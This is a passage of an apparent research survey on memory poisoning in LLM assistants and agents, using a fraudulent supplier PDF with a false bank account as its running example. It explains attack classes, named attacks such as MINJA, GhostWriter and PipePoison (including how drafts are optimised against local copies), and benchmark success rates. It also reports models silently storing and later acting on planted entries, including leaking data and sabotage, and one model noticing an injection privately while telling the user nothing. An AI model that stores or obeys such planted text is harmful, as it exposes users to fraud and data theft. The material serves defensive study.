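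Microsoft's Memora system (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles documents as well as conversations. It divides a file into segments, using the headings if there are any. A model then proposes entries, each with a short label for its subject and a longer value that contains the details. The software compares the new label's embedding with those of the existing labels and selects the closest ones above a set similarity. If a model judges that one of these concerns the same subject, it merges the new details into that entry. Otherwise, the software creates a new one. If a document gives a different account number for a supplier whose details are already stored, a label such as "Bank details for payments to this supplier" would match the existing entry, and the merged value could contain both numbers or only the newer one.

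Every Memora entry also links to an episode, which holds either a summary of the source segment or its exact text. The assistant can recall the episode along with the entry. If the developer has chosen to store exact text, the assistant gets the sentence from page 9 as well as the fact. A summary tells it about the PDF only if the summariser mentioned it.

### How Codex consolidates past sessions

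Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, builds its memory from earlier sessions in two phases. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a file in the program's source code, describes the process, which starts in the background when the user opens a new session. In the first phase, a model reads recent sessions that have been idle long enough and writes a detailed memory and a short summary of each. The software removes passwords and other secrets from the results. If a session yields nothing worth keeping, the software still counts that as a success.

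The second phase combines these results into shared files. The software selects a limited number of session memories, starting with those Codex has used most often, and lists what has changed since the last consolidation. If anything has changed, a separate agent without network access revises the files. Codex can process many sessions in parallel during the first phase but runs only one consolidation at a time, so that two agents never edit the same file at once.

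Codex's main memory file is MEMORY.md. According to *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026), Codex adds a 5,000-token summary to the instructions for every session and searches this file for keywords when the summary is not enough. The article criticises the design for not recording how important an entry is or whether a later decision has replaced it, so a passing note about a bug has the same status as a major design choice.

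Memory in Codex is off by default. OpenAI's user documentation page *Memories* lists a setting that excludes whole sessions from memory if they used external context. Its examples of external context are web searches, tool searches and calls to outside tools through MCP, a standard way of connecting them. The page does not mention files the user opens from disk, which might include a supplier's PDF.

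### How "the PDF says" disappears

A supplier's claim can end up stored as an established fact even if none of these systems malfunctions. The table shows the false line at each step in one plausible series of rewrites.

| Stage | Wording | What the rewrite dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Page 9 of the PDF | "Payments to us now go to account 4471." | |
| The assistant's summary | "The supplier's PDF says that payments now go to account 4471." | the exact words |
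| Extracted fact | "The supplier's bank account is 4471." | the PDF, and the fact that this is a change |
| Merged entry | "The company pays this supplier at account 4471, within 30 days." | any sign that the supplier supplied the number |

The last sentence describes the practice of the clerk's company, although it has never paid anything into that account. Each rewrite follows ordinary rules for good notes. Extraction instructions typically require a short statement that makes sense without the conversation, so the model has to replace "us" with the supplier. They don't typically require it to keep "the PDF says", and dropping the phrase makes the statement shorter and no less clear. For example, the create tool in *Uni-Mem* preserves names, dates and quantities, but its description does not mention sources.

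A later step often can't restore what an earlier one dropped. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember their work with users, includes a prompt for consolidating memories at the end of a session. The model receives only the memories that an earlier step captured, without the conversation, and must not assume anything beyond them. This rule prevents the model from inventing details, but it also means that a model given "The supplier's bank account is 4471" can't find out that the number came from an attachment.

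Dash and colleagues note that when several sources share a context window, a model cannot reliably attribute a statement to its source, even with the full text available. They add that compaction prompts usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

Spencer's experiments suggest that the form of the entry matters. One design, a graph, stored a claim from a received email only as a claim, linked to the person who made it. Another stored flat statements. Spencer sent both a series of six deceptive emails. The flat store presented three of them as fact, including one styled as an invoice, while the graph presented none as fact. The answering model still repeated a statement as fact when it was marked as unconfirmed.

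In a larger test with 14 planted claims, the graph again made no errors, and a model that read the raw chats and emails also made none. Two designs that stored flattened text each failed on two claims. These numbers are too small to show that the designs differ, but they fit Spencer's preferred explanation that a system is safer as long as the claimant's name stays attached to the claim, whether in a graph or in the original text.

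Keeping a claim attached to whoever made it can make a model reluctant to use it. Spencer gave a model all the messages and asked it 220 questions to check that they had answers. Five failed because the only evidence was an email from somebody else, such as a relative, and the model declined to treat it as fact. The clerk's assistant would be similarly cautious about the delivery terms, which are true but rest on the same PDF as the false account. An entry such as "According to the supplier's PDF of 3 March, delivery takes ten days" reduces this problem, because the assistant can repeat it accurately without vouching for it. A system can also use the source to restrict what an entry may do.

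### Choices when nobody is attacking

Storing the original wording saves a model call and avoids rewriting errors. *Memanto* (2026) presents a system that stores entries without using a language model, so they are available at once. The system scored 89.8 per cent on LongMemEval, and the paper concludes that finding the relevant entries matters more than organising them elaborately in advance. There is little reason to paraphrase exact material such as account numbers and contract clauses.

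Rewriting helps later, when the assistant reads the entries. Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 used over 90 per cent fewer tokens than a model that received the whole conversation. Much of that reduction comes from selecting only a few entries, which a system that stores verbatim passages also does. Rewriting also combines scattered remarks and makes entries easier to search by naming the subject where the original said "they" or "it".

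Choosing and merging facts can make the stored record less accurate. Spencer compared stored memories with the facts behind the fictional users' messages. A writer that used a single model call preserved 74.6 per cent of the facts correctly. A two-stage writer preserved 84.5 per cent but used about 4.6 times as many tokens. Assistants later failed 24.2 per cent of the questions about badly stored facts and 1.6 per cent of those about well-stored ones. Bad writing may not account for the whole gap, because some facts may be hard both to store and to answer questions about, and the same model graded both tests. Still, a store in which roughly one fact in seven is missing or distorted should keep its entries traceable to the source text, as Memora and Graphiti do.

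Another choice is how much to store. An eager writer keeps most of what it reads because nobody can predict later questions. The clerk asked only about delivery terms but may need the notice period next month. A sparing writer keeps the store small so that fewer near-duplicates compete in a search. *MemReader* (2026) argues for the sparing approach and presents a model that can write an entry, discard the material, look something up first, or hold the material in a buffer until more information arrives. The consolidation prompt in *DyadMem* likewise tells the model to favor no change over a poorly supported one. Consolidation can also reduce the number of entries without discarding much. Microsoft's *Memora* reports that its system stores 344 entries per conversation, compared with 651 for Mem0, and scored higher in Microsoft's tests.

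Both approaches can lose old information. Spencer followed six fictional users for nine weeks and asked about the earliest events. A design with a fixed space budget answered 96.3 per cent of these questions correctly after three weeks but 72.2 per cent after nine, because it had dropped old material to make room. A store that kept everything and searched by similarity fell from 88.9 to 70.4 per cent, because newer entries on similar subjects crowded the old ones out of the search results. The graph, which kept everything but searched by the people and things in the question, rose from 94.4 to 100 per cent. For an eager writer, search quality matters more as the store grows.

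The last choice is when to write. A memory written immediately is available for the next message and survives if the session breaks off. Writing in the background does not keep the user waiting. Mem0's service, for instance, replies that it has queued the material, and the application can check later whether the write succeeded. Waiting also gives the system more information. Codex waits until a session has been idle for a while, to avoid summarising unfinished work, and Microsoft is studying when a system should postpone a memory until there is enough evidence for it. If the clerk tells the assistant ten minutes later to ignore page 9, a system that has waited can take the correction into account.

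The disadvantage of waiting is that a background writer may create entries after the user has left, when nobody is there to question them. An assistant that writes during the conversation can show the clerk each new entry, and the clerk might wonder why a question about deliveries has produced an entry about a bank account.

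## How text in a document gets itself remembered

An ordinary memory writer may classify the false line in the clerk's PDF as worth keeping, even if no one made a special effort to get it stored. A fraudster who knows how memory writers work can word the document to make this more likely.

### Why a memory writer can be misled

Dash and colleagues trace the problem to nine weaknesses in the model, the system prompt and the software around them. Software can put a label such as "attached document" before the PDF's text, but the model processes the label as more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing ensures that it treats the text accordingly. If page 9 contains an instruction to remember something, the model may follow it as if the clerk had given it.

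A document can also mislead the model without giving it any instructions. The model can't reliably tell which source a statement came from, so it may trust a supplier's claim as much as the clerk's own words or the company's records.

The system prompt seldom corrects either error. Vague retention policies and compaction prompts that ignore sources leave the model to decide what to keep by how important it seems, and a document's author can make a claim seem important by repeating it.

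Dash and colleagues find that agents typically save whatever the model decides to write, with no software check in between, so one misjudgement by the model is enough to store a bad entry. Skills, the stored procedures that some agents create for themselves, are also saved unchecked. If an agent revises its skills after each use, later steps may come to depend on a harmful one, which makes it harder to remove.

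An attacker can also influence when a memory write happens by making a document long enough to trigger compaction while a false claim is still in the context window.

### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues divide attacks by the traces they leave in the text. Strong-signal attacks contain telltale wording, such as a command to remember something, that a classifier could in principle find in the raw document. Weak-signal attacks read like the material a memory writer is supposed to keep, and filters built to detect prompt injection miss most of them.

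| Class | Signal | Write channel | What the clerk's PDF might contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | strong | explicit instruction | a sentence telling the assistant to save the new account |
| Conditional command insertion | strong | explicit instruction | a similar command that takes effect when the clerk next agrees to something |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | strong | compaction | the new account on several pages, in different words |
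| Policy-conformant fact injection | weak | standing policy | a plain statement of the new account |
| False precedent insertion | weak | standing policy | an invented record of an earlier payment to the new account that went well |
| Skill-procedure insertion | weak | turning a finished task into a procedure | payment steps, one of which fetches account details from a source the fraudster controls |

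A conditional command in a document depends on a reply that users often give anyway. For example, the assistant might end its summary of the document with a question, and the user might say yes. The model may then take this real message from the user as approval for the memory write specified in the document.

The last two classes can use almost the same text. An agent that stores an invented success story as a past experience may imitate it later, while an agent that creates skills may turn the story into a procedure and run the harmful step automatically whenever a matching task comes up.

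The line between strong and weak signals is not always clear. Dash and colleagues count repetition as a strong signal, although a repeated claim need not include a command. Their test cases for this class range from commands to claims that blend into the surrounding text.

### MPBench: one model in two agents

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often such attacks work. It has 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each of the first five classes and 240 for skill-procedure insertion. The tasks involve files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack, scripts and skills. A language model wrote the cases from templates.

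In each case, the agent works on a task whose material contains the attacker's text. After the session, a second model, the judge, checks whether the store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, which gives the write rate. The tester then opens a new session and asks a related question, and the judge checks whether the response follows the planted entry, which gives the later-effect rate.

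Dash and colleagues ran the benchmark on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research that can also create its own skills. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. All figures are percentages.

| Class | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: later-effect rate | HERMES: write rate | HERMES: later-effect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
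| Conditional command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| Plausible fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| False precedent | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Skill procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| Average of the classes | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

Plausible facts are the class closest to the clerk's false line. For these, multiplying the two rates gives an end-to-end chance of success of about 27 per cent on HERMES and half a per cent on OpenClaw. Only HERMES supports skill attacks, but they do not explain the gap between the agents, because excluding them would slightly raise the average write rate on HERMES.

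Dash and colleagues attribute the different write rates to how freely each agent stores information. HERMES has a more permissive retention policy, and its memory compaction starts at 2,200 characters, which is less than a page of ordinary text. The difference between the agents matters most for weak-signal attacks, which succeed only if the agent itself decides the content is worth keeping. On OpenClaw, the strong-signal classes average a write rate of about 44 per cent and the weak-signal classes 20 per cent. On HERMES, the averages are 68 and 65 per cent.

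The agents also load memory differently. HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw has to call a search tool to read its memory, and if it doesn't, the entry has no effect. This helps explain why a stored entry changed later behaviour nearly four times as often on HERMES.

Other attacks worked better than open commands on both agents. OpenClaw stored fewer open commands than false precedents, perhaps because training had made the model less likely to accept direct orders in external material. OpenClaw stored conditional commands far more often, but those entries seldom affected the next session, and the two kinds of command had similar end-to-end success rates, about 8 and 9 per cent.

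The results come from one model, and another might behave differently in the same agents. In the email, Slack and web cases, the benchmark supplied the attacker's text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool, and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. A real inbox has no such warning, so the true rates could be higher, but they could also be lower because a real agent might never open the message. The retention policy and the loading method are plausible causes of the difference between OpenClaw and HERMES, but the experiment did not vary them separately, and the two agents differ in other ways.

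### One attack template, six models

Pulipaka and colleagues tested one reusable attack on many models. Their write experiment used 700 pairs, each matching a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, patents, emails and program code. In 500 pairs, the attacker aimed to influence what the assistant says, for example by storing a false brand preference, political opinion or debt. In the other 200, the attacker aimed to influence what an agent does, for example by making it leave a clause out of contracts or send files to an outside address.

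The researchers used the same template for every pair and changed only the goal. To find the template, they had one language model propose wordings and criticise those that failed against a smaller target model. They tried the 30 best candidates on two older Claude models and kept the one that worked best. The search did not involve any of the six models in the main experiment. They counted an attempt as a success only if a stored entry preserved the meaning of the attacker's goal.

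The experiment tested both kinds of memory writer, the assistant using its own tool and a separate manager using an extraction prompt adapted from Mem0. The table shows the write rates as percentages.

| Model | What it says: own tool | What it says: separate manager | What it does: own tool | What it does: separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
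| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

When using their own tool, all six models stored false statements about the user more readily than entries meant to steer an agent's actions. With the separate manager, this was true of every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the entries meant to steer actions, those for leaking data and running hostile commands were generally the hardest to plant, while those for sabotage were among the easiest. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert to requests that look dangerous than to statements that look like ordinary preferences. The sabotage goals they tested include changed amounts and thresholds, so the clerk's false account number would probably be among the easier entries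 to plant.

When Claude stored nothing, it openly refused the hidden request in 42 per cent of cases for goals about what it says, and in 61 per cent for goals about what it does. The other models mostly answered the user's question without mentioning the request, as GPT-5.4 did in about 95 per cent of its cases. In one test with a defence switched on, GPT-5.5 recognised the injection in its private reasoning but gave the user a normal answer. Claude would therefore alert a clerk to a problem with the PDF more often than the other assistants would. Without that warning, the clerk might keep the file and upload it again.

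The separate manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so a planted claim was stored only if the assistant included it in the answer and the manager then saved it. This explains why every model's rate was lower with the manager.

The choice of manager also made a large difference. Pulipaka and colleagues gave five small manager models the same conversations, based on 70 documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's claim in 24.3 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8 per cent. The cautious managers often wrote nothing. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so its figures for separate managers are probably near the top of the range.

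### The same model in a different product

The table compares the models together with the set-ups they were tested in. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each company's product, including its system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. They found that Claude's product wraps an uploaded document in tags that mark its beginning and end, while ChatGPT inserts the text with no visible wrapper except page markers in PDFs. Claude's system prompt includes a warning that stored memories may be malicious, and ChatGPT's includes rules against saving trivial or sensitive facts. For Kimi and DeepSeek, however, the researchers used a generic set-up without such protections.

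The researchers then swapped the set-ups. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything in the ChatGPT-style set-up but less in those modelled on Claude and Gemini. Claude still resisted the action goals in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that part of its resistance comes from training. A company can therefore lower its write rate without changing models by marking more clearly where a document begins and ends and by changing the instructions for the memory tool. But the set-ups are approximations, because they are based partly on leaked system prompts.

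The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites, choosing attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because the attacks were preselected, Claude's result is consistent with its much lower rates in the table. The results show that attacks that succeed in the imitation usually work on the real product too, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work there.

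### Inboxes that store what arrives

The clerk chose to upload the PDF, but an assistant can also process content without the user choosing it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) study an office assistant that processes each email or calendar invitation as it arrives, so an attacker only needs to send a message. In one example, similar to the clerk's case, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address and later sends the user's mail there.

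Researchers tested an attack called GhostWriter in 16 scenarios, five times each, on agents built around A-Mem, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL, a system that stores records of earlier attempts at tasks. Each agent ran with four models, mostly small or inexpensive ones. The average write rate was about 98 per cent, and most combinations reached 100. Only Mem0 and ExpeL fell short of 100. Both transform the content before storing it, and the attacker's claim did not always survive.

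GhostWriter's wording probably accounts for little of this success. Torres and colleagues also sent the agents a standard prompt injection from another benchmark, which was not written to target memory, and the agents stored it about as often. They note that current agents with long-term memory tend to retain every interaction. A system that stores nearly all incoming mail will store nearly all malicious mail too, so the success of an attack depends on whether the assistant later retrieves the entry and acts on it.

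### MINJA, an attack by another user

In the MINJA attack, the attacker is a user of the assistant and needs no document. The attacker sends ordinary-looking queries, and the records of these exchanges enter a memory that other users share. Each record contains a chain of reasoning that leads from a question the victim might ask to a wrong answer. The attacker starts with long prompts and gradually shortens them until they look normal.

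Under the threat model for the clerk's PDF, the fraudster can't do this because they have no account with the assistant. But if the accounts department shared one memory store, any employee there, or anyone who had taken over an employee's login, could try it. One existing shared assistant is Claude Tag, an agent in Slack that serves all members of a channel and builds up shared context for the channel (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026, *MemPoison*).

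The MINJA attack was tested on a store that keeps text verbatim and on three systems that extract and rewrite it, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. The verbatim store kept the attacker's text every time. With the other three, the write rate ranged from 17 to 98 per cent, depending on the system and the subject matter. A system that extracts short facts may drop some steps of a long chain of reasoning or save them as separate entries, and a later search may then find only a fragment.

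Rewriting gave much less protection against simple falsehoods. In a comparison test, Wang and colleagues stated the harmful content in normal conversation, without a reasoning chain or any other device, and the three systems stored it in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts. Extraction breaks up complicated constructions, but a short false statement is already in the form that the writer stores. However, those statements came from someone talking to the assistant, and a writer might be less likely to store a line from an attachment.

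Wang and colleagues' own attack exploits the way rewriting works. It plants an entry that the assistant should recall only when a certain phrase comes up, so the phrase has to survive word for word. They made the phrase resemble a name, because models tend to preserve names when they paraphrase, and put it in one coherent statement with the harmful claim so that rewriting would not separate them. The three systems stored both parts in 91 to 100 per cent of attempts.

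### Optimising for all three steps

An attacker also wants the stored entry to be retrieved later, but wording that helps retrieval can make the text less likely to be stored. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this conflict with four earlier attacks on four memory systems. When they reworded the attackers' texts to match likely future questions, the average write rate fell from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. Processing by the memory writers also reduced the retrieval rate of the original texts, from 93.1 per cent when they were placed directly in the store to 77.9 per cent.

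Their own method, PipePoison, tests each draft on copies of memory systems that the attacker runs locally. It never contacts the victim's system. For each draft it computes three scores between 0 and 1. The first, w, measures how well the attacker's meaning survives writing. The second, r, is 1 if a relevant question retrieves the entry and 0 if not. The third, u, measures how far the entry shifts the agent's answer. The scores give three losses:

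writing loss = 1 − w

retrieval loss = w(1 − r)

use loss = wr(1 − u)

PipePoison revises the part of the text responsible for the largest loss. For example, a draft with a writing score (w) of 0.3 and a retrieval score (r) of 0 has a writing loss of 0.7, a retrieval loss of 0.3 and a use loss of 0, so PipePoison works on writing first. A simpler method that picked the lowest score would work on retrieval, even though most of the attacker's meaning was lost before the search. In a test on one system, the simpler method reached a write rate of 61 per cent and PipePoison reached 76 per cent.

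Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison on 300 tasks with 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. The average write rate was 76.1 per cent when the attacker had practised on the same combination, 67 to 68 per cent when both the agent software and the memory system were unfamiliar to the attacker, and 63 to 69 per cent when the models were unfamiliar too. Continuing to practise until drafts scored higher on the local copies raised the write rate to 93 per cent on a system the attacker had practised on, but lowered it to between 59 and 65 per cent on unfamiliar ones. An attacker who doesn't know which product the clerk uses would therefore do better to stop practising earlier.

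### Why the rates differ so much

Zang and colleagues also tested the earlier attacks under the same conditions as their own. The template of Pulipaka and colleagues had an average write rate of 40.6 per cent and GhostWriter had 41.8 per cent, although both had come close to 100 per cent in their original studies. The model does not explain the template's drop, because Zang and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which had stored the template in 99.4 per cent of attempts with its own memory tool. In the new tests, the attacker's text arrived in a set of three items from a tool, and different memory systems decided what to keep. Zang and colleagues also had to rebuild the attacks, and a rebuilt version may be weaker than the original.

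Planted text is less likely to enter memory when it competes with more content. When the tool returned ten items instead of one, PipePoison's write rate fell from 75–83 per cent to 52–61 per cent. By the same reasoning, one line in a 12-page PDF should be less likely to enter memory than the same line in a two-sentence email, unless the PDF repeats it or presents it as important.

Wording can matter even more. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their template with an older attack, which put the attacker's goal in an invented user review at the end of the document. With its own tool, GPT-5.5 stored false statements about the user in 4.2 per cent of attempts with the review and 99.8 per cent with the template. DeepSeek V4 Pro stored them in 79 per cent of attempts even with the review. A low rate against one attack may therefore mean only that the attacker has not yet found wording that works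 on that model.

Adding a new entry to a store is often easy, but researchers have had difficulty making coding agents overwrite files that the agents already trust.

The fraudster's line contains no command, so MPBench's results for plausible facts are the closest match. With the same model, they range from 8 per cent on OpenClaw to 65 per cent on HERMES. Neither these results nor the earlier figures measure how likely the clerk's assistant is to store the false account. The fraudster does not need to know how likely it is, because sending the same PDF to many companies costs almost nothing.

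## What a planted entry does in later sessions

Suppose the assistant has stored the supplier's account as 4471. The entry has no effect until the software recalls it in a later session by placing it in the model's context window. Systems do this in different ways, which affect how likely a planted entry is to be recalled.

### Three ways to recall an entry

A similarity search returns the k best-matching entries, where k is a fixed number. Without a minimum score, it returns k entries even if none fits well, so a planted entry only needs to rank in the top k. In a store of 20 entries with k = 15, most entries come back whatever the user asks, but in a store of thousands, an entry has to match the request better than almost all the others. The false entry would probably do so when the clerk asks to pay this supplier.

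Some systems instead have a model read the request together with the stored entries, or a list of their names, and pick any that look useful. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes agents that listed the names of all stored facts in each of 324 sessions, but mainly opened a fact when its name matched the task. In one group of sessions, the agents opened an entry in 3 of 54 cases with one set of harmless decoys, and in 12 of 54 with another set that included an entry named as a code review policy. In such a system, an attacker has to give the planted entry a fitting name as well as fitting content.

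The third way is to load everything, up to a limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's automatic notes, so a planted note is in context in every session only if it is above that cut-off. OpenClaw's documentation describes a long-term memory file that the agent loads when a session starts. With this method, every entry within the limit is retrieved, even for unrelated requests, and the outcome depends on whether the model acts on it.

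Some systems combine these methods, as Letta does with its core memory and searchable archive. In Memora, the links from facts to episodes can also bring in text that the search missed. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, the search returned 12 facts, and a harmless one was linked to the episode containing the attacker's text.

Products also change how they handle memory. Pulipaka and colleagues treated ChatGPT as a system that loads every memory. OpenAI now states on its help page that ChatGPT selects relevant information and does not search the user's history for every response. In the newer version, which OpenAI introduced in *Dreaming*, a background process also revises the memory over time, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. This process might reword or drop a planted entry before any session recalls it.

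### 400 goals in new sessions

Pulipaka and colleagues tested recall and use separately from writing. They took 400 of the attacker's goals from their write experiment, 200 about what the assistant says and 200 about what an agent does, and put the matching entries into the store themselves. To get realistic wording, they asked each model to save each goal and used the entry it wrote. If a model refused, they used another model's wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused often, saving only 56.5 per cent of the goals about what an agent does.

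Each test then ran in a new session without the original document. Half the goals were tested with a related request and half with an unrelated one. For goals about what the assistant says, the test was a conversation of three to six turns. A language model wrote the related conversations, and another model rejected any that revealed the goal. The unrelated conversations were based on questions that real users had asked a chatbot. For goals about actions, an agent worked on a task in a simulated workspace, with files and a memory file that contained the planted entry among harmless ones. The researchers created the unrelated requests by shuffling tasks between workspaces.

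The table gives the range across six models, in per cent.

| Planted entry | Later request | Retrieval: a model selects | Retrieval: similarity, k = 15 | Retrieval: similarity, k = 5 | Use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant says | related | 90–95 | 97–99 | 90–92 | 42–85 |
| What the assistant says | unrelated | 3–8 | 34–44 | 3–6 | 0–6 |
| What the agent does | related | 94–98 | 100 | 100 | 60–89 |
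| What the agent does | unrelated | 13–18 | 99 | 98–99 | 6–17 |

The researchers measured how often the models used the entry when it was already in context, whether or not a search would have found it. The low rates for unrelated requests therefore mean that the models usually did not use the entry even when it was in context.

For the similarity search, the store contained 40 to 60 entries. Picking 15 at random would include any given entry 25 to 38 per cent of the time, so the 34 to 44 per cent rate for unrelated conversations is not far above chance. Returning only five entries cut that rate to between 3 and 6 per cent and barely affected related requests.

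Reducing k, the number of entries retrieved, made no difference to entries about actions. Pulipaka and colleagues say this is because requests to an agent resemble operational instructions in general. The choice of harmless entries may also have contributed, since they were facts about the user and the planted entry may have been the closest thing in the store to a work instruction. In a company's store, genuine payment procedures might rank above it.

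Models that used planted entries less often in conversation did not necessarily act on them less often as agents. GPT-5.4 used the planted entry in 42 per cent of related conversations, the lowest rate, but carried out or attempted the planted action in 83 per cent of related tasks. Claude's rates were 69 per cent in conversations and 60 per cent in tasks.

How often the models followed a planted entry also depended on its goal. Instructions to leak data were among the hardest to plant but the most effective once stored. The models followed them in 44 to 67 per cent of cases across related and unrelated tasks combined, compared with 30 to 48 per cent for sabotage, the category closest to a changed account number. A filter that relies on a model's tendency not to store dangerous requests therefore protects against entries that the same model might well follow later.

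### Why useful-looking entries work best

Pulipaka and colleagues call the main mechanism contextual assimilation. The model treats the planted entry as part of the background to the task, such as a preference, a constraint or a step in the user's usual workflow. The same answer can then serve both the user's request and the attacker's goal. When the clerk asks for a payment, the assistant needs an account number, and the false entry supplies one, so using it looks helpful. If the clerk asked for help with a holiday rota, the assistant would have no reason to mention the account.

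When an entry gave the user a made-up health condition, religious practice or financial problem, models often treated it as a firm requirement. Claude and Kimi each used such entries in 51 per cent of conversations, and DeepSeek in 54 per cent. About half of the conversations were unrelated to the entries, and models rarely used them there, so these three models must have used them in nearly every related conversation.

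A planted entry can influence a later session through its prominence as well as its relevance. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which a prominent memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs.

An entry can also cause harm by applying to too many cases. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of how agents form memories, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with poisoned memories on requests inside and outside the memories' proper scope. The model kept to the expected behaviour on 99.4 per cent of requests inside the scope but on only 26.7 per cent of those outside it. For example, a rule that invoices under €100 need no second approval could be correct for one supplier but harmful if the assistant applied it to all suppliers. Someone who tested the entry only on that one supplier's small invoices would find nothing wrong.

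A model that does not use a planted entry usually does not mention it. Claude openly refused in 49 of the 134 agent tasks in which it did not follow the entry, while the other models each refused in between 1 and 12 tasks. Without an open refusal, the user gets a normal result and no warning, and the entry remains in the store for the next related request.

### Multiplying the stages

For GPT-5.5 and goals about what the assistant says, the separate experiments gave a write rate of 99.8 per cent, a retrieval rate of 92 per cent for related requests and a use rate of 54 per cent:

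0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

By this estimate, the attack would succeed end to end about half the time. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a coupled version that carried forward only entries the attack had actually planted. In that test, the attack's end-to-end success rate on GPT-5.5 was 58.0 per cent when a model selected the entries and 54.0 per cent when the system loaded everything. They estimated 60.5 per cent for similarity search.

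The exact product uses conditional rates:

P(success) = P(write) × P(recall | write) × P(use | write and recall)

The vertical bar means "given". In the coupled test, these rates were 100, 95 and 61.1 per cent, which multiply to 58.0 per cent. The 54 per cent in the first calculation also includes sessions in which the selecting model would have left the entry out, and in those sessions the entry probably fit the request less well. Much of the difference may also be due to chance, because each figure is based on about 100 cases. For goals about actions, the estimate was instead too high, at 69 per cent against a coupled result of 65.

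In related tasks, Claude followed 60 per cent of the planted action entries it was given, but in the coupled test the attack got only 3 of 100 such entries into its memory. Claude recalled and followed all three, so the end-to-end rate was 3 per cent. When a model selected the entries, the five models in the coupled test had end-to-end rates of 41 to 74 per cent for related conversations and 3 to 66 per cent for related tasks. For unrelated requests, no rate was above 5 per cent.

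For unrelated tasks, the paper estimates Gemini 3.1 Pro's end-to-end rate with similarity search at 27.5 per cent, which is probably too high. The researchers did not measure how often Gemini followed entries recalled by similarity search, so they borrowed the rate from runs in which a model selected the entries. That model recalled only 12 of Gemini's 66 planted entries, presumably those that fitted the task best, and Gemini followed 5 of them. When the system loaded every entry, Gemini followed 7 of the 66. Similarity search also recalled nearly all the planted entries, so the true end-to-end rate is probably closer to 7 per cent than to 27.5.

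Success rates in other studies need the same careful reading. Lin and colleagues cite an attack, InjecMEM, that worked 76.6 per cent of the time when the system recalled the planted entry, but only 35.6 per cent of the time overall.

### MemoryDojo: one poisoned tool result

Pulipaka and colleagues tested one later session at a time. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow a planted entry through many sessions while the agent keeps working and its memory changes. The benchmark has 155 sequences of sessions, called trajectories. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for agents with tools, and cover office work, travel, banking and messaging in Slack. In 93 trajectories, all tasks belong to one of these domains. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long harmless history.

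In the standard test, the attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result in the first session, and the attacker does nothing after that. Each new session starts with an empty context window, the memory system retrieves what it identifies as relevant, and the agent does its task. When the session ends, the system updates its memory. The attacker's aim depends on the domain. For example, a banking attack tries to make the agent transfer $10 to a certain account, and a travel attack tries to make it recommend a certain hotel.

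Yang and colleagues tested A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. They first used a plain version of the attack and then an optimised one. To produce the optimised version, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a description of the memory system and revised the attacker's text over several rounds. After each round, it received feedback on whether the text had been lost during storage, missed during retrieval or ignored by the agent. These trials took place in a separate environment with different tasks and tools.

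The table shows the results for the 93 single-domain trajectories, in per cent. Each cell gives the figure before and after optimisation.

| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 → 98 | 90 → 93 | 23 → 47 | 21 → 44 | 46 → 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 → 100 | 33 → 31 | 23 → 30 | 8 → 9 | 25 → 30 |
| Letta | 99 → 96 | 65 → 72 | 24 → 64 | 15 → 46 | 17 → 51 |
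| Mem0 | 61 → 77 | 57 → 72 | 14 → 29 | 8 → 21 | 15 → 40 |
| Memora | 98 → 99 | 86 → 93 | 24 → 32 | 20 → 30 | 39 → 67 |

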